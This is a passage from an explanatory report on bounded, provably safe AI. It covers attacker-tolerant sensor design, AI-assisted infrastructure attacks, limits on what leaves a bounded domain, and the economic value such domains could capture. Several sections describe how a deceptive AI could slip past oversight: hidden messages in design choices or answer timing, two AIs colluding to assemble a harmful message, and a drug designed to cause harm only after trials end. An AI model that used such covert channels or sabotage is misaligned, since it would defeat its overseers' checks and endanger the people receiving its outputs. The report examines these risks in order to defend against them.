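With two thermometers, the gatekeeper uses the higher reading. This is at least as high as the uncompromised one, so the gatekeeper never underestimates the temperature by more than 0.5 °C. The attacker can still report 200 °C and force full cooling for as long as the attack lasts. With three thermometers, the gatekeeper uses the middle reading, which is either uncompromised or between two uncompromised readings, so it is always within 0.5 °C of the truth. In general, if an attacker controls up to *f* thermometers, preventing overheating takes *f* + 1 in total, and also keeping the plant working normally takes 2*f* + 1.

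Most plants have sensors that measure different things, such as pressure, flow and temperature, and software works out the plant's state from all of them. If up to *f* sensors might be giving false readings, two different states could each explain the data. Each state would require at most *f* sensors to be wrong, so all but at most 2*f* sensors would fit both. To rule out this ambiguity, the plant needs enough sensors for the software to determine its state even after ignoring any 2*f* of them. The calculation can also become slow. If an attacker may control any five of 30 sensors, there are 142,506 possible sets of corrupted sensors.

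Tolerating false commands requires a larger safety margin. If an attacker takes over the vessel's heater, the temperature can rise by 5 + 2 = 7 °C a minute. If an independent device takes up to three minutes to detect the attack, disconnect the attacker and apply full cooling, the liquid must be at 59 °C or below when the attack begins to stay within the limit, because 59 + 3 × 7 = 80. The owner therefore loses 21 °C of the operating range, even if no attack ever comes. A weaker heater, with a maximum command of 1, would raise the safe starting temperature to 71 °C, but batches would take longer to heat.

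A link that carries little information is easier to defend. Suppose a grid operator can send a solar farm only one number, a target output between 0 and 50 MW. If the verifier shows that the farm's equipment stays safe under every possible sequence of targets, an attacker who hijacks the link could cut the farm's output but not damage its equipment. This works only if the software that reads the number has no exploitable flaw, which formal verification could help to establish. It also protects only the farm, since an attacker who sets hundreds of farms to zero at once could still endanger the grid.

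All these proofs depend on the limit placed on the attacker, and the attack in Poland shows how easily designers could set it too low. CERT Polska reports that energy companies often reuse accounts and passwords across sites. Many of the damaged devices still had their default logins, and the attackers disabled every reachable device of one common type. If three thermometers share a password, an attacker who can corrupt one can corrupt all three, so the model should count separate defences rather than devices.

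In its May 2026 call for verified security software, ARIA similarly warns that a proof may rest on a threat model that omits real routes of attack. The call focuses on attacks that exploit faults in code, and leaves out deception of staff, misconfigured systems and tampering through suppliers. ARIA estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of cyberattack costs come from attacks that do not depend on phishing, other deception or suppliers. That estimate covers all kinds of cyberattack, so the share may differ for industrial plants. In Poland, default passwords and permissive network settings would have let the attackers in even if all the code had been correct.

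### Attacks with AI in late 2026

These weaknesses have become more dangerous because AI is good at finding them. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), published on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers are combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software designed for testing defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that none of the weaknesses involved is new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

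The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The warning refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term that Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traces to a presidential order. According to the FBI, the attackers quickly link many small configuration errors until they have administrative control. The technical signs it lists mostly involve login pages, web services and cloud accounts, not valves or breakers. But the attackers in the Polish case also began with remote-access equipment and passwords, and reached the turbine from there.

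According to Skinner, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to many attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on critical infrastructure organisations. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to the headline of its *Cyber chief* (2026).

The main changes for a safety proof are in the speed and scale of attacks. The attackers at the Polish heat plant spent a week exploring, so its owners had a week in which to notice them. The NCSC warns that AI can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Attacking many devices at once is also getting easier, so the assumption that at most one or two sensors will be corrupted is harder to justify than it was a year ago.

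The FBI recommends isolating affected systems automatically, because people react too slowly. An office can usually do this without physical danger, but cutting off a controller in a plant has physical effects that the world model has to include. Engineers would need to prove that the plant can lose any controller at any moment and still reach a safe state.

### How much does isolation help?

Supporters of closed environments can fairly object that famous attacks are a biased sample, because investigators write reports about boundaries that failed and rarely about intruders who found no way in. The record also contains good evidence that barriers work.

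To cross an air gap, Stuxnet's developers had to do a great deal of work that an attacker with a stolen password and a remote connection could skip. Symantec estimates that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, besides testers and managers. They exploited four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, used two stolen digital certificates, and probably built a copy of the plant's control equipment for testing. They also had to build all the sabotage instructions into the program in advance, because they could not expect to control it over the internet.

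Langner is less optimistic, arguing that later attackers can copy Stuxnet's methods without a state's resources and that people who rely on air gaps don't understand how the attack worked. Both views can be right, because an air gap makes an attack slower and more expensive, but AI is reducing the cost of the skilled labour that accounted for much of that expense.

In Poland, fairly ordinary measures limited the damage. Where an operator's computer had a different administrator password from the usual one, the attackers failed to break in and the computer survived. The wind and solar farms kept running because their generation did not depend on the link the attackers destroyed. CERT Polska reports that the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped. *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, a post by Netresec, which makes network-monitoring tools, also claims that many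 industrial systems now have effective protection at their boundaries, but gives no figures.

Nobody seems to have measured how much isolation lowers the rate of successful attacks. A fair comparison would need isolated and connected plants of similar value to attackers, and owners have little reason to publish their security failures. Designers therefore have no good source for a number to put in a safety certificate. They would do better to assume an intrusion may happen at any time than to assign it a small probability.

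Physical limits are more useful to a proof because they don't depend on keeping the attacker out. The heater in the first section's vessel is too weak to raise it above 90 °C, even if an attacker controls every computer in the building. A spring-loaded relief valve or a melting fuse protects in the same way. An attacker has to visit each plant in person to defeat these protections, so they can't damage a thousand plants in one night.

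Some equipment leaves little room for such limits. A uranium centrifuge has to spin extremely fast to be useful, and a city's breakers have to be able to open. The Saudi key switch also shows that a physical safeguard works only if people use it. But checking a key takes a few seconds, while making sure no intruder is hiding in a network can take months. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had reached the smaller heat plant.

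One-way links fall between software and mechanical limits. They can send readings to head office while blocking commands from outside, but they don't protect against an infected laptop or drive inside the plant. They also prevent remote repairs and block the weather forecasts, prices and grid instructions that an AI controller might need. A laboratory working through a fixed list of experiments could run for weeks without outside input, but a power station that has to follow demand needs a narrow inward link and a proof that covers every message the link can carry.

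## What can go wrong when outputs leave the bounded domain?

A bounded system is useful only if something leaves it. Power stations send out electricity, factories ship goods, laboratories produce molecules or designs, and planning systems set schedules or prices. A proof about the inside of the domain can be valid without establishing anything about how these outputs affect the people who receive them.

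### Which effects can a check at the exit limit?

For some outputs, a limit at the boundary also limits all their later effects. For example, a battery site with a 50 MW connection cannot send out more than 50 MWh in an hour, whatever its controller does. With other outputs, such as a new drug, a gatekeeper can measure the purity of every tablet and still not know what the drug will do to a patient over ten years.

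| Output | What a gatekeeper can check at the exit | Does the check limit later effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power, voltage and frequency | Mostly, because customers' equipment tolerates a known range |
| Machine part | Size, material and strength | Yes for the stated use, but not for other uses |
| Schedule | Every task is on a permitted list | Mostly, if whoever follows it does only those tasks |
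| Price | It lies between a floor and a ceiling | Partly, because many people may react at once |
| Design or program | It meets a written specification | Only for uses the specification covers, and anyone can copy it |
| New drug | Identity, purity and dose | No |
| New organism | Its genetic sequence | No, because it can multiply |
| Written advice | Length and topic | No |

A limit on each item may not be enough. For example, a price ceiling protects every household from a very high price, but a low price can still make many electric cars start charging at once, as in the earlier street example. The grid would need its own limit on how fast the price can change, which would belong in a contract between the two systems.

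### Effects inside and outside the domain

Mateusz arranges the questions for judging a bounded AI in a table with four cells. Here are possible answers for three products.

| Question | Electricity from a battery site | A brake part | A new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large are the effects inside? | A fire in one battery container | A damaged machine | A burst vessel or poisoned staff |
| Can people interrupt them? | Usually, by disconnecting the battery | Yes, by stopping the line | Usually, by stopping the robots |
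| How large are the effects outside? | At most 50 MW more or less on the grid | Crashes in any car that has the part | Unknown |
| Can people interrupt them? | Yes, with one breaker | Slowly, through a recall | Only in part, because ending sales does not cure anyone |

Mateusz counts a system as bounded if the answers in all four cells are enough to infer that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. The larger or less certain the effects, the more confident people need to be that they can interrupt them.

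The number of crashes caused by a flawed brake part depends on how quickly the affected cars are taken off the road. Suppose 100,000 cars have a part that causes one crash every 10 million kilometres. If each car stays on the road throughout a 60-day recall and travels 40 kilometres a day, the cars will cover 240 million kilometres and have about 24 crashes after the manufacturer has found the fault.

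Interruption also depends on people noticing a problem before its effects become unacceptable, which Mateusz states as an assumption. This assumption might hold for a drug that damages the liver within a week, but it would not hold for one that causes cancer ten years later. Mateusz also wants a boundary that keeps effects from spreading out of the domain, but a drug is useful only if it has effects outside the domain.

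Mateusz describes, perhaps not seriously, a proposal in which the research AI learns science only from texts in Sumerian, an ancient language of Mesopotamia. A less capable AI translates its work into English, but only if the text is about medical research. The language barrier would make it harder for the research AI to manipulate staff, and any unexplained Sumerian on the internet would be a sign that it had escaped. But the translator checks a text's topic, not its consequences, so it would pass on the recipe for a harmful drug.

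### Proving that an answer is the only one

A design can also carry a hidden message. Suppose an AI designs a bracket with ten bolt holes, and each hole could go in either of two positions 0.1 mm apart without weakening the bracket. That gives 1,024 versions that all pass the strength check. By choosing a particular version, the AI could send a message to another AI that reads the file. It could also choose the version that serves some aim of its own, such as the one that wears out soonest.

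Ammann proposes requiring the AI to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit, the information in a choice between two options.

In the earlier example of a town with two generators, the cheapest secure plan takes 100 MW from the distant generator and 50 MW from the local one. It is unique because each megawatt moved to the local generator adds £30 an hour, and moving any to the distant one breaks the N-1 rule. A gatekeeper that accepts only this plan leaves the AI no choice. If the gatekeeper accepted any secure plan, the AI could take anywhere from 50 to 150 MW from the local generator.

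Even if each question has only one valid answer, an AI that may decline to answer can convey up to one bit per question, or 100 bits over 100 questions. It can also send information by choosing when to answer. If it can answer in any one of 1,024 seconds, it can convey up to 10 more bits each time, unless the operators hold every answer until a fixed moment. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an invented conversation about how much an AI would have to be restricted to make it safe, mentions the timing problem and the same remedy.

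If uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the information in the AI's choice. Choosing one of 1,000 acceptable designs conveys log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. A hundred such choices convey about 1,000 bits, enough for a sentence of 125 characters. That is far too little to leak a copy of a large AI model, which is trillions of bits, but plenty for a password. Dalrymple's 2023 post *A list of core AI safety problems* includes a similar measure, which limits the complexity of plans so that they can't contain very large messages.

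*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) proves a limit of this kind for a group of AI models, some of which may be unsafe. The method considers up to *R* candidate answers and accepts one or none. The unsafe models can influence the result by at most the choice of a whole number from 1 to *R* + 1, which is 4 bits when *R* is 15. The method requires enough overlap among the answers the safe models would give.

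An AI's output can cause harm even if it contains very little information. If one of two drugs is poisonous, a one-bit answer is enough to select the poisonous one. Limiting the information in an output therefore helps only if every permitted answer is acceptable by itself. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) requires this of its "low-bandwidth Oracle", an AI that can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe.

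Answers that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that operators trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask one AI for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, the two AIs could each supply half of a harmful message. The same applies to the hundred designs, since a 10-bit limit on each still allows 1,000 bits in total. Operators would have to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, and there is no obvious way to do that for an AI much more capable than they are.

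### How many useful tasks have one right answer?

Calculations have unique answers, and so do yes-or-no questions about whether a schedule breaks a rule. Many planning problems can also have unique answers, if the specification asks for the cheapest plan and includes a rule for breaking ties. But the AI then has to prove that every other plan is worse, which is usually much harder than proving that one plan is safe.

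Probabilities are another candidate output. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that each question put to it should have only one valid probability, because a choice among equally correct answers would let hidden goals influence events. Data and prior beliefs together usually determine a single value. Exceptions include questions with contradictory assumptions. Any answer follows from such assumptions, so people have to avoid asking these questions.

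A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), also treats the right probability as fixed by the data, but a trained system only gets closer to it over time, so its answers can still vary within the remaining error. If the correct probability is 0.61 and operators tolerate errors of 0.01, an answer with six decimal places can take about 20,000 values, which is about 14 bits of information. Rounding to a whole percentage reduces this to three values.

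Publishing a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, whose investors and customers reacted to its predictions. A company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60 per cent of the published figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 with no prediction made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from cases in which nobody saw its prediction, a design meant to remove any incentive to manipulate readers. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its published predictions remained wrong.

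In that experiment, a published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. When people react more strongly to a prediction, more than one answer can be correct. If an AI forecasts a petrol shortage, drivers may fill their tanks and cause one, and if it forecasts no shortage, there may be none. Either forecast would then be accurate, so the AI's choice of forecast determines whether there is a shortage. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask.

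Design problems rarely have only one answer. A part with 20 dimensions and ten acceptable values for each has 10<sup>20</sup> possible versions, or about 66 bits of choice. Requiring standard sizes that leave only two acceptable values per dimension would reduce this to 20 bits. For a drug, a gatekeeper could demand the first suitable molecule in some fixed order, but the AI would then have to prove that every earlier molecule was unsuitable.

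After successive restrictions, the AI in Arbital's conversation only tries to prove theorems chosen in advance. A checker reports a 0 or a 1, and then the operators destroy the system. The sceptic accepts that this might be safe but calls it useless, because in his field the hard part is thinking of the theorem. If the AI suggests the theorems, it again has a wide channel for influencing people. The sceptic is too dismissive, since proofs about existing software would be valuable, but he is right that people must specify the question completely to leave the AI no freedom in its answer.

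### Good surprises and bad ones

In an online discussion of the 2024 paper that defined guaranteed safe AI, a commenter objected more broadly that a system that can produce outputs that help in ways nobody had considered can probably also produce outputs that harm in such ways. The commenter argued that a rule strict enough to exclude those harmful outputs would also exclude the helpful ones.

The commenter was answering a supporter who had proposed training the AI to prefer simple designs and to have no preference among equally simple ones. This would leave less room for hidden messages, and the supporter thought it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The commenter replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out, which doesn't make a design more complicated, and that penalising complexity might also remove useful features. To the commenter, the proposal looked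 like a method in which nobody had yet found a flaw, which is much weaker than a guarantee.

The objection is right about drugs and advice but too broad for some other products. An AI might invent an unexpected shape for a heat exchanger that saves a lot of energy, and an engineer could still calculate the highest pressure it will withstand and how much heat it can release. People know which effects of a heat exchanger could be dangerous, so they can set limits on them without anticipating the design, whereas the possible effects of a drug are unknown.

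Effects on people's opinions are especially hard to limit. *A list of core AI safety problems* suggests penalising plans that make the world diverge from what would have happened without powerful AI. The proposal's model would make few assumptions about human behaviour, so the AI could best limit divergence by leaving people alone. A commenter asked how to measure divergence, since every useful plan has countless side effects, and how the rule would permit those effects while forbidding propaganda. The list does not define the measure. Supplying a town with clean water changes people's lives far more than a misleading leaflet does, so a measure based only on the amount of change would penalise the water supply more than the leaflet.

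### The dispute over DNA synthesis

DNA synthesisers make genetic material to order. Dickson and Ammann disagree about whether such a machine could come with a proof that its products are harmless.

Dickson thinks such a proof would need a simulation of the whole body covering several years. That is far out of reach. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need to start from detailed measurements of a body, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 million gigabytes.

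Ammann's test of whether a virus could enter human cells avoids this, because each comparison of two proteins would require modelling only a patch of cell surface about 100 nanometres in radius. Much of the disagreement comes from the two of them answering different questions.

| Question about a sequence | What the check needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is it on a list of known dangers? | The list and a way to compare sequences | It misses dangers that are not on the list |
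| Could it help a virus enter human cells? | A cautious model of many pairs of proteins | It blocks useful products and covers one kind of harm |
| Could it ever harm anyone? | A model of human bodies and of everything people might do with it | Nobody knows how to build the model |

Dickson is persuasive about the third question. Ammann is right that safety engineers don't have to answer it, because a test can be sound without being precise. But her test is sound only if the protein model never misses a pair that would let a virus in, and a model that is right 99 per cent of the time does not meet that standard. The test also does not cover toxins, which can injure people without infecting them, or diseases of crops and animals. Each would need its own specification.

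A cautious test may also reject many harmless viruses. Suppose a virus makes 30 proteins and the test compares each with 5,000 proteins on human cells, or 150,000 pairs in total. If the test wrongly flags one harmless pair in 100,000, and these errors are independent, it will reject about 78 per cent of harmless viruses. Even a perfect test would block some vaccines and gene therapies, because they work by entering human cells.

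Ammann's longer-term plan would permit some flagged material once researchers had an antibody to neutralise it. This would let through some useful products, but an antibody in a database protects nobody until manufacturers produce it and patients receive it, so the guarantee would depend on how quickly a health system could respond.

Another supporter of provable safety suggested that a synthesiser should make only sequences that an approved body has digitally signed. Engineers could try to prove that the machine obeys this rule without modelling any biology, and the approved body would remain responsible for judging which sequences are safe. Dickson points out that a buyer would still have to know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes linking the proof to the machine cryptographically, though she accepts that this requires hardware nobody has tampered with.

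### How regulators handle effects they cannot predict

Drug regulators usually require trials of a new medicine on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then on thousands, and they continue to collect reports after approval. The trials expand only if the previous stage has revealed no unacceptable harm. Regulators don't ask for a proof that the drug is harmless, and they accept some known harms if the benefits for a particular group of patients are greater.

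The resulting evidence has the same limits as a plant's record of trials without a failure. If none of 3,000 people in a drug trial has a certain reaction, its rate could still be nearly 1 in 1,000. At that rate, almost 10,000 people would have the reaction if 10 million took the drug. Mateusz adds that some effects may appear only in the long run, or only in kinds of patients the trial did not properly represent.

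Drugs are also harder to test when an AI designs them. Mateusz warns that an overeager search may find a drug that does well on the tests but turns out to be disastrous. A malicious AI could deliberately look for a molecule whose harm appears after the trials end. Drug trials protect against bad luck and human error, but they were not designed to catch a capable opponent who knows how long they last. Longer trials would help, as would having independent researchers choose some of the tests after the AI has submitted its molecule.

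For machine parts, manufacturers can rely more on calculation. They state the loads and temperatures a part can take, test samples until they break, and number each batch so they can recall it. The stated conditions work like the assumptions in a proof, and a customer who ignores them loses the protection.

All these methods depend on releasing a small amount at first and being able to stop. This is possible with tablets and brake parts, but not with an organism that spreads by itself or a design that people have already copied. One remedy for designs is to keep the file inside the domain and release only the object. If a new valve turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer can stop making it, but that won't stop others from making it if the drawings have been published.

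## How much of AI's value can bounded domains capture?

Keeping AI inside bounded domains means giving up whatever it could have done outside them. Critics argue that most of AI's value lies outside such domains, and that supporters of guaranteed-safe AI rarely quantify the loss.

### The objection

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their 2024 paper, complains that supporters switch between two kinds of AI. They argue that the method is feasible by pointing to closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI urgently needs rigorous guarantees. The AI in the second argument is general. It talks to people, writes programs and acts on the internet, and the first argument leaves out most of these uses. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledges that the two arguments often come from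 different people.

The strongest form of the objection is that supporters can't claim both safety and most of AI's benefits. If people use capable AI only where a proof is possible, they lose most of those benefits. If they also use it everywhere else, the proofs protect some factories and power stations, but the general systems stay as dangerous as before.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved as well as an AI with goals of its own. This assumes that people can state their problems formally. They can for a delivery schedule, but nobody knows how to formally specify a good letter of condolence or a fair divorce settlement.

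Ammann replies to critics that she meant the method only as one part of a portfolio, not as a complete answer to AI risk. Her position is consistent, but it doesn't show how large that part is. Another commenter asked her what fraction of economically valuable work the plan would cover if it limits dangerous AI to tasks where people can prove that an answer is the only correct one.

### A rough estimate by sector

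There is no accepted answer, but the calculation itself is simple. For each sector of the economy, let *s* be its share of output, *g* the percentage by which AI could raise that output, and *c* the part of the gain that people could get in closed settings. Then

share captured = Σ(*s* × *g* × *c*) ÷ Σ(*s* × *g*)

where Σ means adding up over all sectors. In the table, the output shares are approximate, rounded figures for the United States in the mid-2020s. The other numbers are assumptions, which readers can replace with their own.

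| Sector | Share of output | Gain from AI | Contribution to total gain | Obtainable in closed settings: low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, utilities, mining, farming | 14% | 10% | 1.4 points | 30% | 70% |
| Transport and construction | 8% | 10% | 0.8 | 5% | 30% |
| Shops, wholesale, hotels, other services | 18% | 10% | 1.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Software, telecoms, media | 5% | 40% | 2.0 | 10% | 60% |
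| Finance, professional and business services | 20% | 30% | 6.0 | 2% | 20% |
| Health, education, government | 21% | 20% | 4.2 | 0% | 10% |
| Property, mostly rents | 14% | 5% | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 16.9 per cent of output. Closed settings capture 0.78 percentage points of that gain (about 5 per cent of it) in the low case and 4.22 points (25 per cent) in the high case.

The low case counts mainly equipment under one owner's control, plus a little software and calculation. The high case assumes verifiers improve enormously, and also counts office tasks with checkable answers, such as reconciling accounts, calculating taxes and planning staff rotas.

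The physical domains in the first two rows, which include the factories and grids that supporters usually cite, capture only 3 to 7 per cent of the total gain. More than half of the high case comes from software and from finance, professional and business services. If those two rows stayed at their low figures, the high case would fall from 25 to 13 per cent. The answer therefore depends more on how much digital work people can specify precisely than on how well engineers can make a factory a closed environment.

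Changing the expected gains matters less. If robots tripled AI's gain in manufacturing and the other sectors in the first row, the range would rise to 8–31 per cent. If AI's gain in finance and business services doubled instead, the range would be 4–24 per cent.

In his 2024 plan, Dalrymple assumed that a successful programme would capture 20 per cent of the profit from unconstrained AI, above the 5 per cent that his strategic model required. Profit and output are different measures, but 20 per cent is near the top of the range here and depends on similarly optimistic assumptions about verification.

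Sectors are also a crude unit, because one job can include both tasks that can be verified and tasks that can't. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the American economy in 2030, treats each job as a bundle of tasks, with a nurse as its example. A verifier might be able to check that an infusion pump stays within its dose limits, but not that the nurse has calmed a frightened patient. The scenarios range from business as usual to growth faster than any in history. The share of AI's value that bounded domains capture would stay the same if every sector's gain grew in proportion, but it may shrink in the fastest scenarios. In those, the harm to wages and job prospects falls on knowledge workers, which suggests that AI would be doing much of their work, and most of that work is hard to verify.

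The numbers for closed settings are the weakest in the table because they have no track record. In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed-safe AI vaporware and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that this was unfair, since the 2024 paper was less than a year old and funded projects were under way. That reply was reasonable then, but it is less reasonable now that ARIA has cancelled the work meant to test a certified controller against uncertified ones.

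Output statistics largely exclude free services and understate the value of things the rest of the economy relies on. Utilities produce about 2 per cent of American output, but a long blackout would stop much of the rest. The estimate also leaves out the value of preventing attacks, which could be larger than any gain in production.

### Where people use AI now

Current use provides a partial check on these assumptions, but the data are limited. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few AI companies hold most of the data on real use and public datasets lean towards casual conversations.

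In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company, which has rebuilt much of its work around AI agents. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Each employee produced more code, sales staff closed more sales, and the company processed more contracts per person. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

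Code is the only one of these three products that a verifier could check in depth. A sale depends on what a customer wants, and while a program can confirm that a contract contains every required clause, it can't confirm that the other side will honor it. Anthropic is not a typical company. Other firms may use AI less for code and more for dealing with customers and suppliers, which would make their work harder to verify.

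In research, the most common use, data analysis, looks more promising. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on a study of 207,049 sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of the sessions, and for 48.1 per cent of those in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A verifier could prove that a program calculates an average correctly, but not that the average answers the scientist's question or that the measurements were any good. The most common use is also not necessarily the most valuable, since the scientists surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysis.

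| Use of AI | What a proof could cover | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The program meets its specification | The specification describes what users need |
| Office work | Arithmetic, rotas, required clauses | Negotiation, sales, judgements about people |
| Research | Calculations, mathematical proofs | Choice of question, quality of the data |
| Consumer assistants | Spending limits, permitted websites | Whether the advice is good |

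Revenue would be a better guide to value than the number of sessions, because a company may pay thousands of pounds for one long programming job while a free user's many conversations earn nothing. A revenue split weighted towards software would favour the high case. But not all spending on AI programming goes to software that can be checked, because much of the work is deciding what a program should do, and customers often find that out only after using it.

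### Billions, or hundreds of millions a year?

ARIA measured the value of individual domains differently in its two plans. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in a domain where full deployment would have a net present value of billions of pounds, which is a total over time. In 2026 Ammann wrote of benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The smaller figure therefore doesn't show that ARIA had lowered its ambitions.

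Net present value is the sum of all future benefits, with later ones given less weight, minus the costs. A benefit of £300 million a year for 20 years, discounted at 3.5 per cent a year, is worth about £4.3 billion today before costs. Dalrymple's criteria for choosing a domain also included benefits of hundreds of millions a year, so the scale has hardly changed.

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives the cost of balancing Britain's grid "over 2022/3" as £7 billion, to show how much even small improvements could save. That figure almost certainly covers two years rather than one. The Nuclear Industry Association, a British trade body, added £4.19 billion for 2022 to £2.85 billion for 2023 and got £7.04 billion.

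Most readers would take "2022/3" to mean the financial year from April 2022 to March 2023. ESO's *Balancing Costs* (2024), a report by the grid's operator, gives a balancing cost of £4.1 billion for that year. The cost fell to £2.4 billion the following year, largely because wholesale energy prices fell. National Grid ESO's *Annual Balancing Services Spend Report 2022 / 2023* (2023) gives a lower figure for 2022/23, £2.6 billion, but it leaves out the bids and offers that the operator accepts in its main balancing market.

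The cost has since risen again. It was £2.7 billion in 2024/25, according to pv magazine, and £3.1 billion in 2025/26, according to the *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) from NESO, as the operator is now called. A realistic starting point for AI is therefore about £3 billion a year, less than half of ARIA's figure.

Better control could save only part of that. In 2024/25, £1.7 billion of the £2.7 billion went on thermal constraints, which arise when power lines are full. When the wind blows hard in Scotland, the lines to the south cannot carry all the power, so the operator pays Scottish wind farms to stop generating and pays power stations elsewhere to start. Balancing cost about £24.8 million on 12 March 2026, the most expensive day of the financial year, and £2.5 million a week later, when there was little wind.

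An AI controller can only send power down existing lines. ESO considers building the network and making the best use of it the most effective way to cut costs, but new lines can take up to 14 years. An AI controller would also have to find savings beyond those the operator can make by other means. NESO estimates that better planning of equipment outages saved £329 million in March 2026 alone, and Energy Market Price (2026) reports a NESO projection that adjusting each line's limit to the weather could save consumers up to £400 million in 2030.

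If it cut the remaining cost by 10 per cent, it would save about £310 million a year. This is a guess, but it agrees well with Ammann's "hundreds of millions". Electricity bills might fall by less, because cutting balancing costs can require extra spending elsewhere in the system, as NESO's *Balancing costs* explains. But balancing is only part of a grid's spending, and better planning could also save fuel before any balancing is needed.

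### Can many narrow applications add up?

Britain's economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so a saving of £300 million is 0.01 per cent of output. Ammann replies that one general workflow could produce many such applications. If Britain's economy had the sector mix shown in the sector table, it would take about 80 applications of this size to reach the low case and about 420 to reach the high case.

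Ammann's 2026 plan lists 39 example domains, from compilers to water treatment. If each were worth £300 million a year, they would total about £12 billion, half of the low case. The list is illustrative, and some entries, such as energy dispatch, could be worth more. Others would be hard to make into closed environments, including robots that work among people and systems that decide which patients to treat first.

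Most of the additional value would have to come from smaller applications, so the cost of each new world model matters a great deal. Suppose that, for ten years, 100 applications would each save £30 million a year and another 1,000 would each save £3 million a year. If a verified model costs £50 million to build, only the first 100 are worth doing. If AI cuts that cost to £5 million, the other 1,000 become worthwhile too, and the total saving doubles from £3 billion to £6 billion a year.

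AI is already making models and proofs much cheaper to write. It does less to reduce the cost of inspecting sites, measuring equipment and getting usable data from suppliers, which HASH found difficult. For a small factory, those costs could exceed the savings even if the proof were free.

A general workflow is also different from a general AI. A thousand verified controllers can run a thousand plants, but none of them can help a plant's owner with a lawsuit. That would first require a new world model, and nobody knows how to build one for a lawsuit. Much of the appeal of a general assistant is that people can give it tasks no one planned for.

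### Uses that need reliability

Supporters also argue that it is unfair to compare verified AI with unverified AI in markets that unverified AI cannot enter. Dalrymple looked for applications where unreliability was already a serious barrier to automation. He expected a gatekeeper to extend AI's use beyond entertainment, media, advertising and sales to business-critical work. If a regulator will never let an unverified AI control a plant, the choice there is between verified AI and no AI.

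To test this in the sector table, suppose that half of AI's gain in manufacturing, utilities, mining and farming is available only to verified AI. Unrestricted AI then gains 16.2 per cent of output instead of 16.9, and the high case rises from 25 to 26 per cent of that gain. The argument is correct but makes little difference, because the sectors where proofs work best account for a small part of the total.

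The lack of a safety guarantee does not always prevent AI from being deployed. Operators let AI control Google's data centres and the Japanese distillation column on the basis of ordinary safety limits and testing. A certificate is most useful where those methods don't satisfy the owner or the regulator, and nobody has measured how many such places there are.

A better version of the argument is that verification could save people time. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If a small program could check some of that output, employees could rely on that part without reading it. This benefit grows as agents produce more, and it doesn't require anyone to ban unverified AI. Ammann similarly argues that without better verification, society will suffer security failures and miss out on useful applications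 that nobody trusts enough to adopt. But a checker saves time only on output that has a specification, and someone still has to read the specification.

### Checkable work that is not physical

A closed domain can still be important, as mathematics is. A proof checker doesn't need a model of the physical world or human behavior. A theorem may earn nothing directly, but cryptography, engineering and computing all depend on mathematical results.

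Software matters more to the estimate. Of the 39 domains in Ammann's plan, 15 concern programs, parallel computing or computer chips, while seven concern controlling physical equipment. As evidence of what AI can do, she cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs by itself, a job that might take a person two to 17 weeks. Rebuilding is unusually easy to check because the original program shows what the new one should do, whereas a company that wants a new product has no such reference.

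Verified software also has to work in the open world. A web browser can be proven free of memory faults and still display a fraudster's page. The proof is useful because it removes one route of attack, but the value people get from browsing comes from pages that nobody has verified.

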